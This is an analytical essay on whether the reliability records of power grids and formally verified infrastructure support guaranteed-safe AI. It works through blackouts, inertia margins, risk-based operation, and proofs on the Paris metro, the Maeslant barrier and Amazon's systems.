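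The blackout of 14 August 2003 came closer to an experiment, because the organisation overseeing reliability across much of the American Midwest had no working state estimator for several hours that afternoon. An analyst had stopped its automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgotten to restart them. The alarm software had also failed at the Ohio utility where the trouble began. Three major lines sagged into trees in under 40 minutes, and the operators did not realise how weak the grid had become. The cascade that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force blamed both poor awareness of the grid's condition and the utility's failure to trim its trees.

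This is evidence for the third premise, because it shows what can happen when operators can no longer see the model's results. But it is a single case with several causes. Working alarms might have been enough to prevent the failure, and so might trimming the trees near the power lines.

### Margins also come from models

Defenders of the method can reply that it makes no sense to credit margins instead of models, because operators use models to decide how large the margins should be. Engineers also use fault calculations to set relays, and operators learn much of their judgement on simulators. Taking away the models would change all the other protections.

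The reply is right about part of the margin. In the city with three identical lines, the 800 MW import limit comes from the model, and so does the margin of 400 MW in unused capacity. But a cautious operator might cap imports at 760 MW. The extra 40 MW protects against errors in the model, which a guarantee based on the model doesn't cover. Its size can't be derived from the model's assumptions, so the operator has to base it on experience of past errors or guess.

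British practice shows how hard the two are to separate. A power station's spinning rotors store kinetic energy, and when another station fails they release some of it, which slows the fall in frequency. Engineers call this inertia. NESO keeps it above a minimum, sometimes by paying power stations to run when market prices alone would not have made it worthwhile. In 2025 NESO proposed cutting the minimum from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, a measure of the stored energy, and estimated that this would save £96m a year.

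The effect follows from a short formula. If a grid at frequency f suddenly loses generation ΔP and its rotors hold energy E, frequency at first changes at the rate

df/dt = −f × ΔP / (2E)

Suppose 1.2 gigawatts of generation fails while the frequency is 50 cycles a second. The frequency then falls by 0.25 cycles a second each second if E is 120, and by about 0.29 if E is 102. If nothing else reacted, it would reach 49.2, one of the thresholds NESO uses to grade severity, after 3.2 seconds with E at 120 and about 2.7 seconds with E at 102. Batteries and other reserves would therefore have about half a second less to respond under the proposal.

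The energy regulator Ofgem asked an outside engineer to check the proposal. In *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) accepted the principle behind it. NESO defines the risk from a disturbance as its probability multiplied by its impact, and weighs reductions in risk against their cost. Bell also agreed that, broadly, Britain can lower its operating costs without unduly increasing risk. He pointed to recent experience with batteries that respond quickly to changes in frequency, and noted that any store of energy can do the same job if it is large enough and the grid can draw on it fast enough.

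Bell was less satisfied with the evidence. He found that NESO had not shown clearly enough that its simulations reproduce a wide range of real events, or that disturbances are as improbable as it claims. He also found that some dangers needed clearer treatment. For example, many small generators have a device that disconnects them when frequency changes too quickly or the voltage jumps, because this can mean that they have been cut off from the main grid. A disturbance elsewhere could trigger these devices by mistake, and the grid would then lose more generation than in the original failure. Nine of the 15 respondents to Ofgem's consultation opposed the change.

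As a rough calculation, suppose a national blackout would cost £5bn. Saving £96m a year is then worthwhile as long as the lower inertia adds less than 96/5,000, or about 1.9 percentage points, to the annual chance of a blackout. That is one extra blackout in 52 years, so a decade without one at the lower level would be little evidence that the saving justified the risk. NESO has to rely on its model instead, so the model's quality is very important and needs to be checked by some other means.

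### Savings that come out of the margin

The case for AI control of grids has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Dalrymple expects part of the saving to come from running the grid closer to its limits, yet he credits conservative practice with much of the past success. For instance, operators keep spinning reserves, which are power stations running below full output so that they can make up a sudden loss. He writes that such methods "have served us well for decades".

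The good record came from using models and wide margins together. If an AI controller keeps the model but narrows the margins, the record is no longer direct evidence about how the grid will behave. Suppose the city has capped imports at 760 MW for 20 years without an outage. That is evidence that a 40 MW margin was enough, but not that a 10 MW margin would have been.

Old data could still help, if the operator kept it. Suppose engineers compare the flows that the model predicted after each line failure in the 20 years with the flows that the meters recorded. If the largest error was 12 MW, even counting very hot days and storms, they have a reason to cut the margin to perhaps 20 MW. If the errors on hot days were much larger than the rest, they should cut it only in mild weather. A record of the model's errors is much more useful for this than a record of outages, because every line failure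 adds a measurement whether or not anyone lost power. Bell similarly recommends that NESO publish evidence that validates its simulations and give its policy writers convenient access to archives of operating data.

AI can also save money without reducing margins. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a study that simulated one bitterly cold week in Europe. In the simulation, an AI application that adjusted the heating and cooling of buildings more than doubled the system's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Another, which moved demand to cheaper times of day, also improved reserves but had little effect on prices. A safety specification for an AI controller could require the controller to keep the present margins and save money only in other ways.

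Some savings replace one protection with another, as when batteries replace spinning rotors. A rotor releases its energy automatically because it is physically locked in step with the grid, whereas a battery has to measure the frequency and respond through software. Bell therefore asks NESO for evidence that its fast battery service is effective and reliable under a wide range of conditions, and wants better assurance of the control software that companies install on their equipment. Decades of experience with rotors do not show how reliable batteries will be, although batteries may well be the better protection.

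### What Britain is asking operators to change

The British government is considering a wider change of the same type. Its *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), which set the terms for an independent review, mentioned the prospect of autonomous grids run by advanced AI. The government published the resulting report, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), on 8 September 2026. In it, Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, recommends a move to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning" and calls for clear governance as the AI gains autonomy. Energy minister Martin McCluskey summarised the first aim as a "probabilistic grid" in *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision* (2026).

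The city with three unequal lines shows how this differs from N-1. Under N-1, the city may import at most 750 MW, because losing line A would overload line B. Suppose importing another 150 MW would save £20 per megawatt-hour, or £3,000 an hour. In calm weather, line A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the overload would cost £10m on average. The expected loss is £1,000 an hour, so a risk-based operator would import 900 MW. In a thunderstorm, the chance of failure might rise to 1 in 1,000, which would raise the expected loss to £10,000 an hour, and the operator would return to 750 MW.

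Risk-based operation has a safety advantage because the operator can prepare for the loss of two lines when a storm makes it likely, whereas N-1 uses the same list of contingencies in all weather. But safety then also depends on the estimated probabilities of failure. The N-1 limit of 750 MW is the same whether line A fails once a year or once a month, but the risk-based choice of 900 MW is wrong if the true chance of failure in calm weather is above 3 in 10,000, which is three times the estimate. Estimates for rare failures are often uncertain by more than a factor of three.

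Risk-based operation would also bring control rooms closer to guaranteed-safe AI, which can accept an upper bound on the probability of harm in place of a full proof. This weakens the vindication argument, because most of the long record belongs to fixed rules with built-in caution, and the practice most like the AI proposal has the shortest history. Britain has balanced risk against cost in managing frequency only since 2021. Drawing on more than 80 survey responses and over 40 expert interviews, Yu (2026) writes in *Interim AI Adoption Plan* that probabilistic management, decentralised control and autonomous operation are neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world.

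The expected benefits again include needing less equipment. Yu expects Britain to use its existing equipment better and so build fewer new assets. In its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the UK government hopes to avoid "precautionary overbuild". Some of that extra equipment may be pure waste, but some may be the spare capacity that has absorbed errors nobody had modelled, and it's hard to tell which is which before an unusual day.

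Keeping the old methods would not preserve their record of reliability, because the grid is changing, and rules that worked for coal plants may fail on a grid full of batteries and solar panels. Britain used to rely on a few large power stations with predictable output. Now it has millions of smaller devices, and the UK government reports that balancing instructions from the National Energy System Operator's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000.

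The transition to AI may carry its own risks. In a working paper described by RAND, researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid and gradually increased the number of operators using AI. Overall performance began to decline because the operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves and respond in time.

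## What happened where infrastructure ran on formal proofs

Grid operators simulate failures from a list, which does not prove that the grid is safe in every case. They could not list every combination of failures, because a grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs of components that could fail together and about 167 billion sets of three.

A proof can cover cases that nobody has ever run. Suppose a driverless train is moving at v metres a second and must stop before a point d metres ahead. If its brakes take b metres a second off its speed every second, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Its computer makes a decision every t seconds, and lets the train carry on at a steady speed until the next decision only if

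vt + v²/(2b) ≤ d

By the next decision the train has covered vt metres, so it has d − vt metres left. The rule ensures that this is at least v²/(2b), which is enough to stop. This algebra covers every speed and distance, whereas testing covers only the combinations tried.

The proof depends on the braking rate, b. With b = 1 metre per second squared, a train moving at 20 metres a second needs 200 metres to stop. If wet leaves on the rails reduce b to 0.8, the train needs 250 metres and may overshoot by 50, even though the algebra is correct. Guaranteed-safe AI would rely on arguments of this kind, so the railways, flood defences and computer systems that already use them are a closer precedent than a control room.

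### The driverless metro in Paris

In the 1980s RATP, which runs the Paris metro, was preparing to use a computer system called SACEM to keep trains apart on one of the city's regional express lines. The software had more than 60,000 lines of code, and people at RATP worried that it might be unsafe, so engineers wrote a mathematical model of the finished code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that the engineers found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before the system entered service in 1989.

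For the next system, RATP wanted the proof to be part of the design from the start. Engineers using the B method first state mathematically what must always be true, such as that a train can stop before the end of the track it has been given. They add detail in steps until the description is precise enough for a tool to translate it into code. At each step, another tool generates proof obligations, which are small theorems that together show the more detailed description still satisfies the original statement.

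Line 14 opened in October 1998 without drivers, and RATP's suppliers had built all its safety-critical software this way. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, gives 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved almost 92% of these automatically. People had to guide the remaining 8.1%, or about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months. Bonvoisin puts the code at 150,000 lines, so the sources evidently count it differently. The proofs covered only the functions that matter for safety, so a train could sit in a tunnel for an hour without violating any proved property.

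The companies behind the system say that nobody has found a bug in the proved software, in testing or in service, since they completed the proof. CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, advertises more than 25 years of reliability in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). It also quotes an RATP official who said that "the software was almost perfect the first time", but he said so in April 1998, six months before the line carried passengers. The record may well be excellent, but it comes from people with an interest in it, and an independent log of the line's faults would be much better evidence.

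The engineers knew that the proof left gaps, and they covered some of them by other means. A proof about software doesn't help if the processor adds two numbers incorrectly, so the trains use coded processors. These attach check codes to the data, and a computing error will almost always produce an invalid code. RATP also has a tool that checks configuration data against the safety constraints, because correct software with the wrong map of the track could stop a train in the wrong place.

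The proof tools can contain errors too. They apply a library of logical rules, and experts review the rules that the tools cannot prove. *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a post by david on the same mailing list, mentions later checks that found errors in 20 of 274 reviewed rules, or about 7%. A faulty rule doesn't make every theorem that relies on it false, but the rate is surprisingly high for the part of the process that is supposed to be beyond doubt.

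Bonvoisin describes another weak point, in a later system that lets RATP combine equipment from different suppliers. Some of that system's safety constraints came only from expert review, and no document explained the reasons for them, because the suppliers wanted to protect their trade secrets. A future supplier could misread such a constraint and then prove, correctly, that its software obeyed the wrong rule. To reduce this risk, RATP commissioned a proof for the whole system. Since 2010 it has also run its own proofs on suppliers' software, and Bonvoisin reports that these reveal unsafe scenarios nobody expected.

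### The storm surge barrier near Rotterdam

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from the North Sea. Its two hollow walls normally rest in docks on either side of a shipping canal about 300 metres wide. When a storm surge threatens, the docks flood, and the walls float to the middle of the canal, fill with water and sink to the bottom. Since October 1998, a computer system called BOS has decided when to close and reopen the barrier. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, explain that the designers considered a computer safer because people fail at complex tasks of this kind about once in 1,000 times.

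They set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that BOS would fail to close the barrier when necessary, and 1 in 100,000 on the chance that it would fail to reopen the barrier. The second limit is stricter because water from the Rhine builds up behind a closed barrier and could destroy it from the inside.

Engineers proved much less about BOS than about Line 14, although BOS often appears in lists of successful proofs. They wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of C++. They used a tool to show that the modelled processes for communication between BOS and the outside world could not deadlock, meaning that no two of them could wait for each other forever. Chaudron and colleagues report that engineers analysed only very small parts of the design this rigorously and did not completely prove any line of the program code.

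The specifications still helped. Engineers found more errors while writing them than while checking them afterwards, since a vague requirement can't be specified exactly. Most later problems arose in modules that had no formal specification or had one written in a hurry. This evidence comes from interviews with the project's staff, and no second team built BOS without formal methods for comparison.

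A later group of researchers found discrepancies between the specification and the code of one BOS module, which determines whether the water level is too high, according to *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025). Programmers had translated the specification into C++ by hand, and nobody had proved the translation correct.

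### What the barrier's reassessment found

The limits for BOS cover only the software. The barrier as a whole also needs working pumps, valves, engines, electricity and maintenance crews, and has two limits of its own. In 2006 Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for flood protection, reported that the barrier met neither. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006) gives the figures per closure or opening.

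| | Failure to close | Failure to open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for BOS alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Limit for the whole barrier | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reassessment in 2006 | Limit missed; 1 in 100 judged attainable | Limit missed |

Even the 1 in 100 chance of failure to close, ten times the permitted chance, depended on a programme of improvements that included a new, risk-based approach to maintenance. Bijl calculated that this higher chance of failure raised the water levels that dikes downstream of Rotterdam had to withstand by up to about 20 centimetres.

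Nobody proved that BOS met its own failure limit of 1 in 10,000, and a proof that processes never deadlock doesn't yield a failure probability. If BOS did meet its limit, it would account for only 1% of the total failure probability of 1 in 100, and the rest would come from machinery and people. That would fit the idea that failures move to whatever the proof doesn't cover. But the 1 in 100 covers everything from software to pumps, so nobody can tell from it which part was weakest.

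Operating experience can't settle the question either, because few storms are severe enough to need the barrier. Even 100 successful closures in a row wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, because a barrier with that rate would have a 37% chance of the same result.

Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) notes that Dutch law sets a maximum chance of failure to close for storm surge barriers but none for failure to open, and recommends adding measurable requirements where this matters. The omission is serious because the designers of BOS had treated failure to open as the more critical of the two.

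The evaluation also describes how one model's conclusion becomes another's assumption. When engineers calculate the loads on dikes behind a barrier, they assume that the barrier never collapses. This is reasonable if collapse is rare enough to add very little to the risk of flooding. If collapse is more likely than they think, they underestimate the loads on every dike behind the barrier.

### Proving the barrier's next control system

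Rijkswaterstaat wants to replace the barrier's software. Interreg North Sea, the European programme that supports the work, says that the agency needs very reliable software but cannot test it on the barrier. Beers and colleagues therefore modelled BesW, the system that operates the pumps, valves and dock doors on instructions from BOS. They translated a design containing 15,000 lines of low-level code into a model of about 5,000 lines.

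They used model checking, in which a tool determines whether a property holds in every state a model can reach. The BesW model has about 5 × 10¹⁴ states, so a computer examining a million per second would need almost 16 years to get through them. The tools first remove details that cannot affect the property being checked, and they completed each check within 40 minutes.

Of the 40 properties, 36 held immediately. Three more held after the team corrected their wording. In one of those three, the barrier experts had deliberately left out a condition to test whether the method would reveal the omission. The last property came from an outdated specification and was wrong. While building the model, the team also found a fault in the design itself. If some pumps broke down, the system could switch on more of the others than its electricity supply allowed.

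Beers and colleagues had to simplify the model to make this feasible. They allowed only certain water levels and left out some combinations of broken pumps and valves. They also assumed that BOS sends commands in a sensible order and never tells a wall to move out while the dock door is shut, although the design doesn't rule this out. The proof about BesW therefore assumes that BOS behaves correctly, but the code in at least one BOS module had failed to match its specification.

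In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher verified 17 properties of the software for the machines that push the barrier's walls, including how it responds to faulty sensors. He ran into similar limits and left out a few situations because they made the model too large. Beers and colleagues report that this work exposed four false properties, which they trace to errors in the functional description.

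A proved design also has to be turned into a working system. Rijkswaterstaat admits in a tender document that it has tried to replace the barrier's system under several conventional types of contract and that all of them have failed, partly because very few people have the necessary knowledge.

### Computer networks and Amazon's outage

Computer networks are well suited to proofs because their behaviour follows written rules. Suppose a small network has addresses numbered 0 to 255. A firewall admits outside traffic for addresses 0 to 127, and a router behind it sends traffic for 100 to 200 to a customer database. A verification tool compares the two ranges without sending any test messages and finds that they overlap from 100 to 127, so outsiders can reach the database at 28 addresses. A tester who tried ten addresses at random would have a 31% chance of missing all 28. If the ranges had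 not overlapped, the tool would have proved that outsiders could not reach the database at any address.

Amazon and Microsoft have used tools that formally verify router configurations in their clouds since the 2010s. The proof holds as long as the routers follow their rules and run the configuration that the tool read.

Amazon also checks designs for its cloud services with model checkers. In 2015, its engineers reported finding subtle bugs in the design of DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. One bug could have lost customers' data, but only after a sequence of at least 35 steps that testers were unlikely to try. The model covered how DynamoDB copies data between servers and tracks which servers belong to each group.

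On 19 and 20 October 2025, DynamoDB became unreachable for almost three hours in Amazon's largest cloud region, in northern Virginia. Apps and websites around the world failed with it, and some of Amazon's other services took most of the following day to recover. According to Amazon, the fault was in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entry in the internet's address directory. Several identical programs apply numbered plans that list which machines customers should reach. One program, running unusually slowly, checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, a second program installed a much newer one. The first program then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second program deleted old plans in a routine cleanup, including the one the first program had just applied. This left the directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair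 it.

Model checkers are good at finding this sort of fault, since it needs only a few steps in an unlucky order. Whether Amazon had formally checked this automation is not publicly known. The published successes concern how DynamoDB stores data, a different part of the service. If Amazon had not checked the automation, the fault lay outside the proved part. If it had, the model left out such a long delay, the running code differed from the model, or the check did not cover whether the entry could end up empty.

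A backlog in the system that manages Amazon's physical servers also prolonged the recovery. When DynamoDB came back, that system had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them, and it made no progress until engineers intervened. Amazon's engineers had warned about this kind of problem in their 2015 account. They knew how to use formal specifications to find logic errors, but feedback between the parts of a large system can also slow it down and keep it slow, even if every part follows its logic correctly.

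### Proofs under attack

An attacker looks for the conditions under which a system fails, so surviving an attack is stronger evidence than the same period of normal operation. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, rebuilt the software of several vehicles with formally verified components, including seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs separate. Hired attackers received full control of the camera software on a helicopter but could not get from there to the flight controls. Ammann cites the programme as proof that the approach can work, since the verified components held up under sustained attack on real machines.

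However, enemies may have years rather than the weeks these attackers had. The original proof of seL4 also assumed that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that could let a program read memory reserved for the kernel. The proof gave no protection against this, so the developers of seL4 had to add a separate defence. The proof was also long, at about 200,000 lines for an original kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code. Ammann acknowledges that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, and hopes that AI will change this.

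### Where the faults went, and which cases people publish

None of these cases includes a confirmed failure of a proved property under the conditions its proof assumed. That is good news about proof as a technique, but it is partly true by definition, because if a proof is correct, any remaining faults must be somewhere else, however many there are. The total number of dangerous faults that remain is a more useful measure. Formal methods clearly reduced that total, which would otherwise have included the 20 unsafe scenarios in SACEM and the overloaded pumps in the barrier's design, but nobody has counted the faults that were left.

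Ammann expects that as proofs cover more, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The Dutch experience supports this. The outdated property and the misleading descriptions all came from official documents that experts had used for years, and only a formal model exposed them. A model can expose a problem when two documents contradict each other or when the design breaks a written rule, but it can't reveal a danger that appears in none of the documents, such as a delay that nobody thought possible.

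Published successes don't show how often projects succeed. *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice*, by Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, lists subways, the Maeslant barrier and cloud services among the successes of formal methods. Slides from Interreg North Sea (2026) also present DynamoDB and the Maeslant barrier as successes, five months after Amazon's outage. Such lists combine very different achievements. On Line 14, engineers proved the software that drives the trains. At Amazon, they found bugs in a design. At the barrier, they recently verified a model for software that nobody has yet been able to buy.

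Outsiders often can't check the claims. The Dutch government keeps the exact BesW model confidential for reasons of national security, although Beers has published the 40 properties. A company whose proof project fails has little reason to write about it, and one whose verified system develops a fault may blame the hardware or the operators, sometimes rightly. To estimate how well proofs protect infrastructure, researchers would need a register that records every proof project when it begins and every serious fault afterwards, with an independent judgement of its cause.

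## The argument from failures outside the model, tested on the Iberian blackout

At the Maeslant barrier, most of the risk may have come from parts that engineers had never proved safe. People who think the grid record undermines guaranteed-safe AI argue that large blackouts also start outside the part that the model covers. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst failures of systems run on models are mostly edge failures, where the model has stopped being true.
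2. A guarantee based on a model sets no bound on the probability of harm in those conditions.
3. For advanced AI, the worst failures are the ones a guarantee most needs to prevent, because people may be unable to recover from them.
4. So a good average record does not show that such guarantees would make advanced AI safe.

The second premise follows from what a guarantee is. The third depends on how bad a failure of advanced AI could be, which evidence from grids can't settle. Blackouts can test the first, but only if some blackouts could turn out not to be edge failures. After any disaster, someone can say that the model must have been wrong somewhere, since nobody planned the disaster. If that were enough, the premise would be true of every failure, and blackouts couldn't test it. Testing the premise therefore requires checking how each cause relates to the model people were using at the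 time.

### Four kinds of cause

The city with three identical lines and an 800 MW import limit could lose power because of a missing condition, which is something the model doesn't represent at all. An example would be the unlisted pair of lines on the same towers.

It could also lose power because of a modelling error, where the model includes the right thing but describes it wrongly, as with the repaired line that took more than half the power.

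With a broken assumption, by contrast, the model correctly describes what someone has agreed to do, but they don't do it. Suppose the operator imports 900 MW and relies on a power station in the city to supply 100 MW within five minutes of a line failure. The model describes the contract correctly, but the station can't start because its owner has let the starter motor rust.

Finally, a supervisor may ignore a warning. The screen shows that losing any one of the three lines would overload the other two, but the supervisor does nothing because replacement power is expensive.

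Missing conditions, modelling errors and broken assumptions all lead to edge failures, because each would have made the premise of a guarantee false. An ignored warning does not lead to an edge failure, because the model was true and gave the right answer. A better model would have shown the same overload. The fault lies with the supervisor, a company that rewards cheap operation, or a regulator that tolerates it. Guaranteed-safe AI offers a partial remedy, because the verifier blocks an unsafe action instead of advising against it. But people would still decide whether to install the verifier and whether to switch it off when it blocked something profitable.

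Each kind of failure also needs a different remedy. Engineers can find modelling errors by comparing predictions with measurements. Broken assumptions require inspections and penalties, or a model that allows for broken promises. If the model lets the power station supply anything from 0 to 100 MW, the model is sound whatever the owner does, but the import limit goes back to 800 MW. Missing conditions are the hardest to fix, because somebody has to think of them first.

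### Reactive power and voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power about 90 seconds after the first generators disconnected. The blackout affected about 55 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, convened a 49-member Expert Panel, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind. It began with voltage that was too high, whereas other large blackouts began with overloaded lines or falling voltage.

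*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains reactive power for non-engineers. Coils store energy in a magnetic field, and capacitors store it in an electric field. On an alternating-current grid, both take in energy and give it back twice in every cycle, or 100 times a second in Europe. This energy does no useful work because the flow averages out to zero. Reactive power measures the size of the flow, in megavars (Mvar). A coil takes in energy when a capacitor gives it back, so engineers say that coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage.

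A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its capacitance produces a roughly constant amount, while its inductance absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 100 Mvar and absorbs 160 Mvar at full load. On balance it absorbs 60 Mvar, which lowers the voltage. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, 40 Mvar, so on balance it produces 60 Mvar, which raises the voltage. Reducing the load on the lines therefore tends to raise the voltage.

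Reactive power also travels badly. The flow between two points is roughly

Q ≈ V₂ × (V₁ − V₂) / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends and X grows with the length of the line. To send a lot of reactive power a long way, an operator would need a larger voltage difference than the limits allow. A region with too much of it needs something nearby to absorb it.

Conventional power stations can control voltage automatically and smoothly. Grid operators can also connect large coils called shunt reactors when the voltage is high, which Spain's operators do by hand. Wind and solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can control voltage too, and Portugal uses its larger plants in this way. But Spain's rules had them run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate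 the effect in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), which they later revised to draw on the final report. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it generates, so a 500 MW fall in output removes about 100 Mvar of absorption.

### What the operator had calculated

It was an ordinary spring day, and wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, accounted for about 70% of Spain's generation. According to Bialek, only ten conventional plants were controlling the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west.

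One more generating unit, in Andalusia, should have been available on the day of the blackout. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the Expert Panel's earlier factual report, explains that the unit became unavailable the evening before and that another replaced it overnight. After security assessments that morning, Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

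In the trade press, Digital Substation reports that the grid met the N-1 criterion all morning, in every calculation that the transmission operators had coordinated. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) claims only that the regional centre that checks operators' plans against one another found no N-1 violations at the planning stage. This narrower claim is safer, because passing a check in advance is weak evidence of the grid's actual condition at 12:32. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that the public reports it examined don't document which tools the Spanish control room had or how well they worked. Two large Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review.

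Red Eléctrica (2025) says in its June account of the blackout that it planned that day, as on any other, on the assumption that all generators met the technical rules.

On the morning of the blackout, the voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30, though Gouverneur shows it staying within Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts (kV) for the 400 kV grid. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said in comments reported by pv magazine that there had been instability since nine and that control centres had been making calls about it. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, or about one every two minutes if spread evenly from nine o'clock. Control-room software typically repeats its analysis every five or ten minutes, so an operator may take several actions before seeing the effect of the first.

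### How the cure for the oscillations raised the voltage

A disturbance can make the spinning generators on a grid swing against one another as if springs connected them. At 12:03, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. This lasted about five minutes, and investigators later traced it to the controls of a single plant that fed the grid through an inverter. At 12:19, Iberian generators began to swing against those of eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a slower pattern that engineers already knew well.

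The swings died away after the operators followed a protocol that Spain and France had agreed. The operators reconnected ten lines to tie the grid together more tightly, reduced exports to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. They also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the swings.

But most of these steps also raised the voltage. The extra lines produced reactive power and took load off the others. Lower exports reduced the load further, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed reactive power. ENTSO-E's slides on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describe the rise as a natural result of the measures and say that the voltage was still within the operating range. EPRI, however, argues that the operators treated the symptoms of the oscillations but not their cause.

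Operators did reconnect some reactors, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32. At that point about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in use.

### The last minute and a half

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW, smaller ones totalling 208 MW disconnect, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
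| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting, disconnects |

The transformer near Granada had been absorbing 165 Mvar. When a relay disconnected it because of high voltage, that absorption was lost and the voltage rose further. Suppose a neighbouring plant has a relay that trips at 242 kV, and the voltage there is 239 kV, which leaves a margin of 3 kV. If each 100 Mvar of lost absorption raises the voltage nearby by 2 kV, then losing 165 Mvar raises it by 3.3 kV, and the second plant trips. A third plant nearby has a margin of 5 kV and could have withstood the first loss. But if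 the second plant had been absorbing 100 Mvar, the total rise is 5.3 kV, and the third plant trips as well.

The first three groups of trips totalled just over 2,000 MW. Bialek notes that until 12:33:18 the transmission voltage was below 435 kV, a level at which power plants should have stayed connected. The voltage then rose sharply, and generators disconnected all over Spain.

The loss of generation made the frequency fall, which triggered automatic load shedding, a measure that disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid. Load shedding is the right response to a shortage of power, but here it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further. Investigators found that the grid would have collapsed even without load shedding. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to a passage of the final report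 quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

According to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Europe's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. But in Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds before the collapse. The earlier oscillations didn't violate any criterion on the scale either.

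### Sorting the causes

The Expert Panel found no single root cause. Its findings fit the four kinds of cause roughly as follows.

| Cause | Kind |
|---|---|
| Some conventional generators did not absorb reactive power as the operator expected | Broken assumption, and partly a modelling error |
| Some plants had relays that tripped at a lower voltage than the rules allowed | Broken assumption |
| Other relays tripped on voltages inside plants, which grid-wide studies don't normally check | Missing condition |
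| Plants at fixed power factor changed their output very quickly | Missing condition |
| Rooftop solar panels disconnected without the operator being able to see it | Missing condition |
| Operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time | Modelling error, if studies counted them as available |
| Overvoltage had caused trouble in earlier years | Ignored warning, in a loose sense |

Red Eléctrica blames the generators for not absorbing reactive power as required. Albustami and Taha explain that the rules gave each large conventional generator a reactive power target that depended on the voltage, and counted the service as delivered if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour met the target. The Expert Panel reports that several generators fell short of this threshold on the morning of the blackout, but it does not conclude that they broke the rules, since some may have had exemptions.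 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and the big generating companies in April 2026, and Bialek, writing in August, knew of no results.

Better compliance might not have prevented the blackout. A generator could miss its target for a quarter of every hour and still comply, while the whole collapse took a minute and a half. The rules didn't specify how fast a generator had to respond or penalize it for falling short. A planner who treated a compliant generator as a source of fast voltage control was therefore making a modelling error, even if every company complied.

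The relay trips are harder to classify. Digital Substation says that at least ten of them broke the applicable rules, so those would count as broken assumptions. But a relay could also trip for a good reason that the control room could not see. Suppose engineers set a transformer so that 380 kV on the grid side gives 220 kV on the plant side. When the grid reaches 418 kV, it is only 4.5% above its nominal 400 kV, but the plant side is at 242 kV, 10% above its nominal 220 kV. The grid-side voltage at the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV when it tripped. Albustami and Taha point out that standard N-1 tools check voltages on the transmission grid and ignore the thresholds of relays inside plants.

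The reactors show how a model can be right on one timescale and wrong on another. Spain had about 42% of its reactor capacity in reserve at 12:32. A study that counted this reserve would have been right if the operators had had ten minutes. But manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic devices could have limited the voltage.

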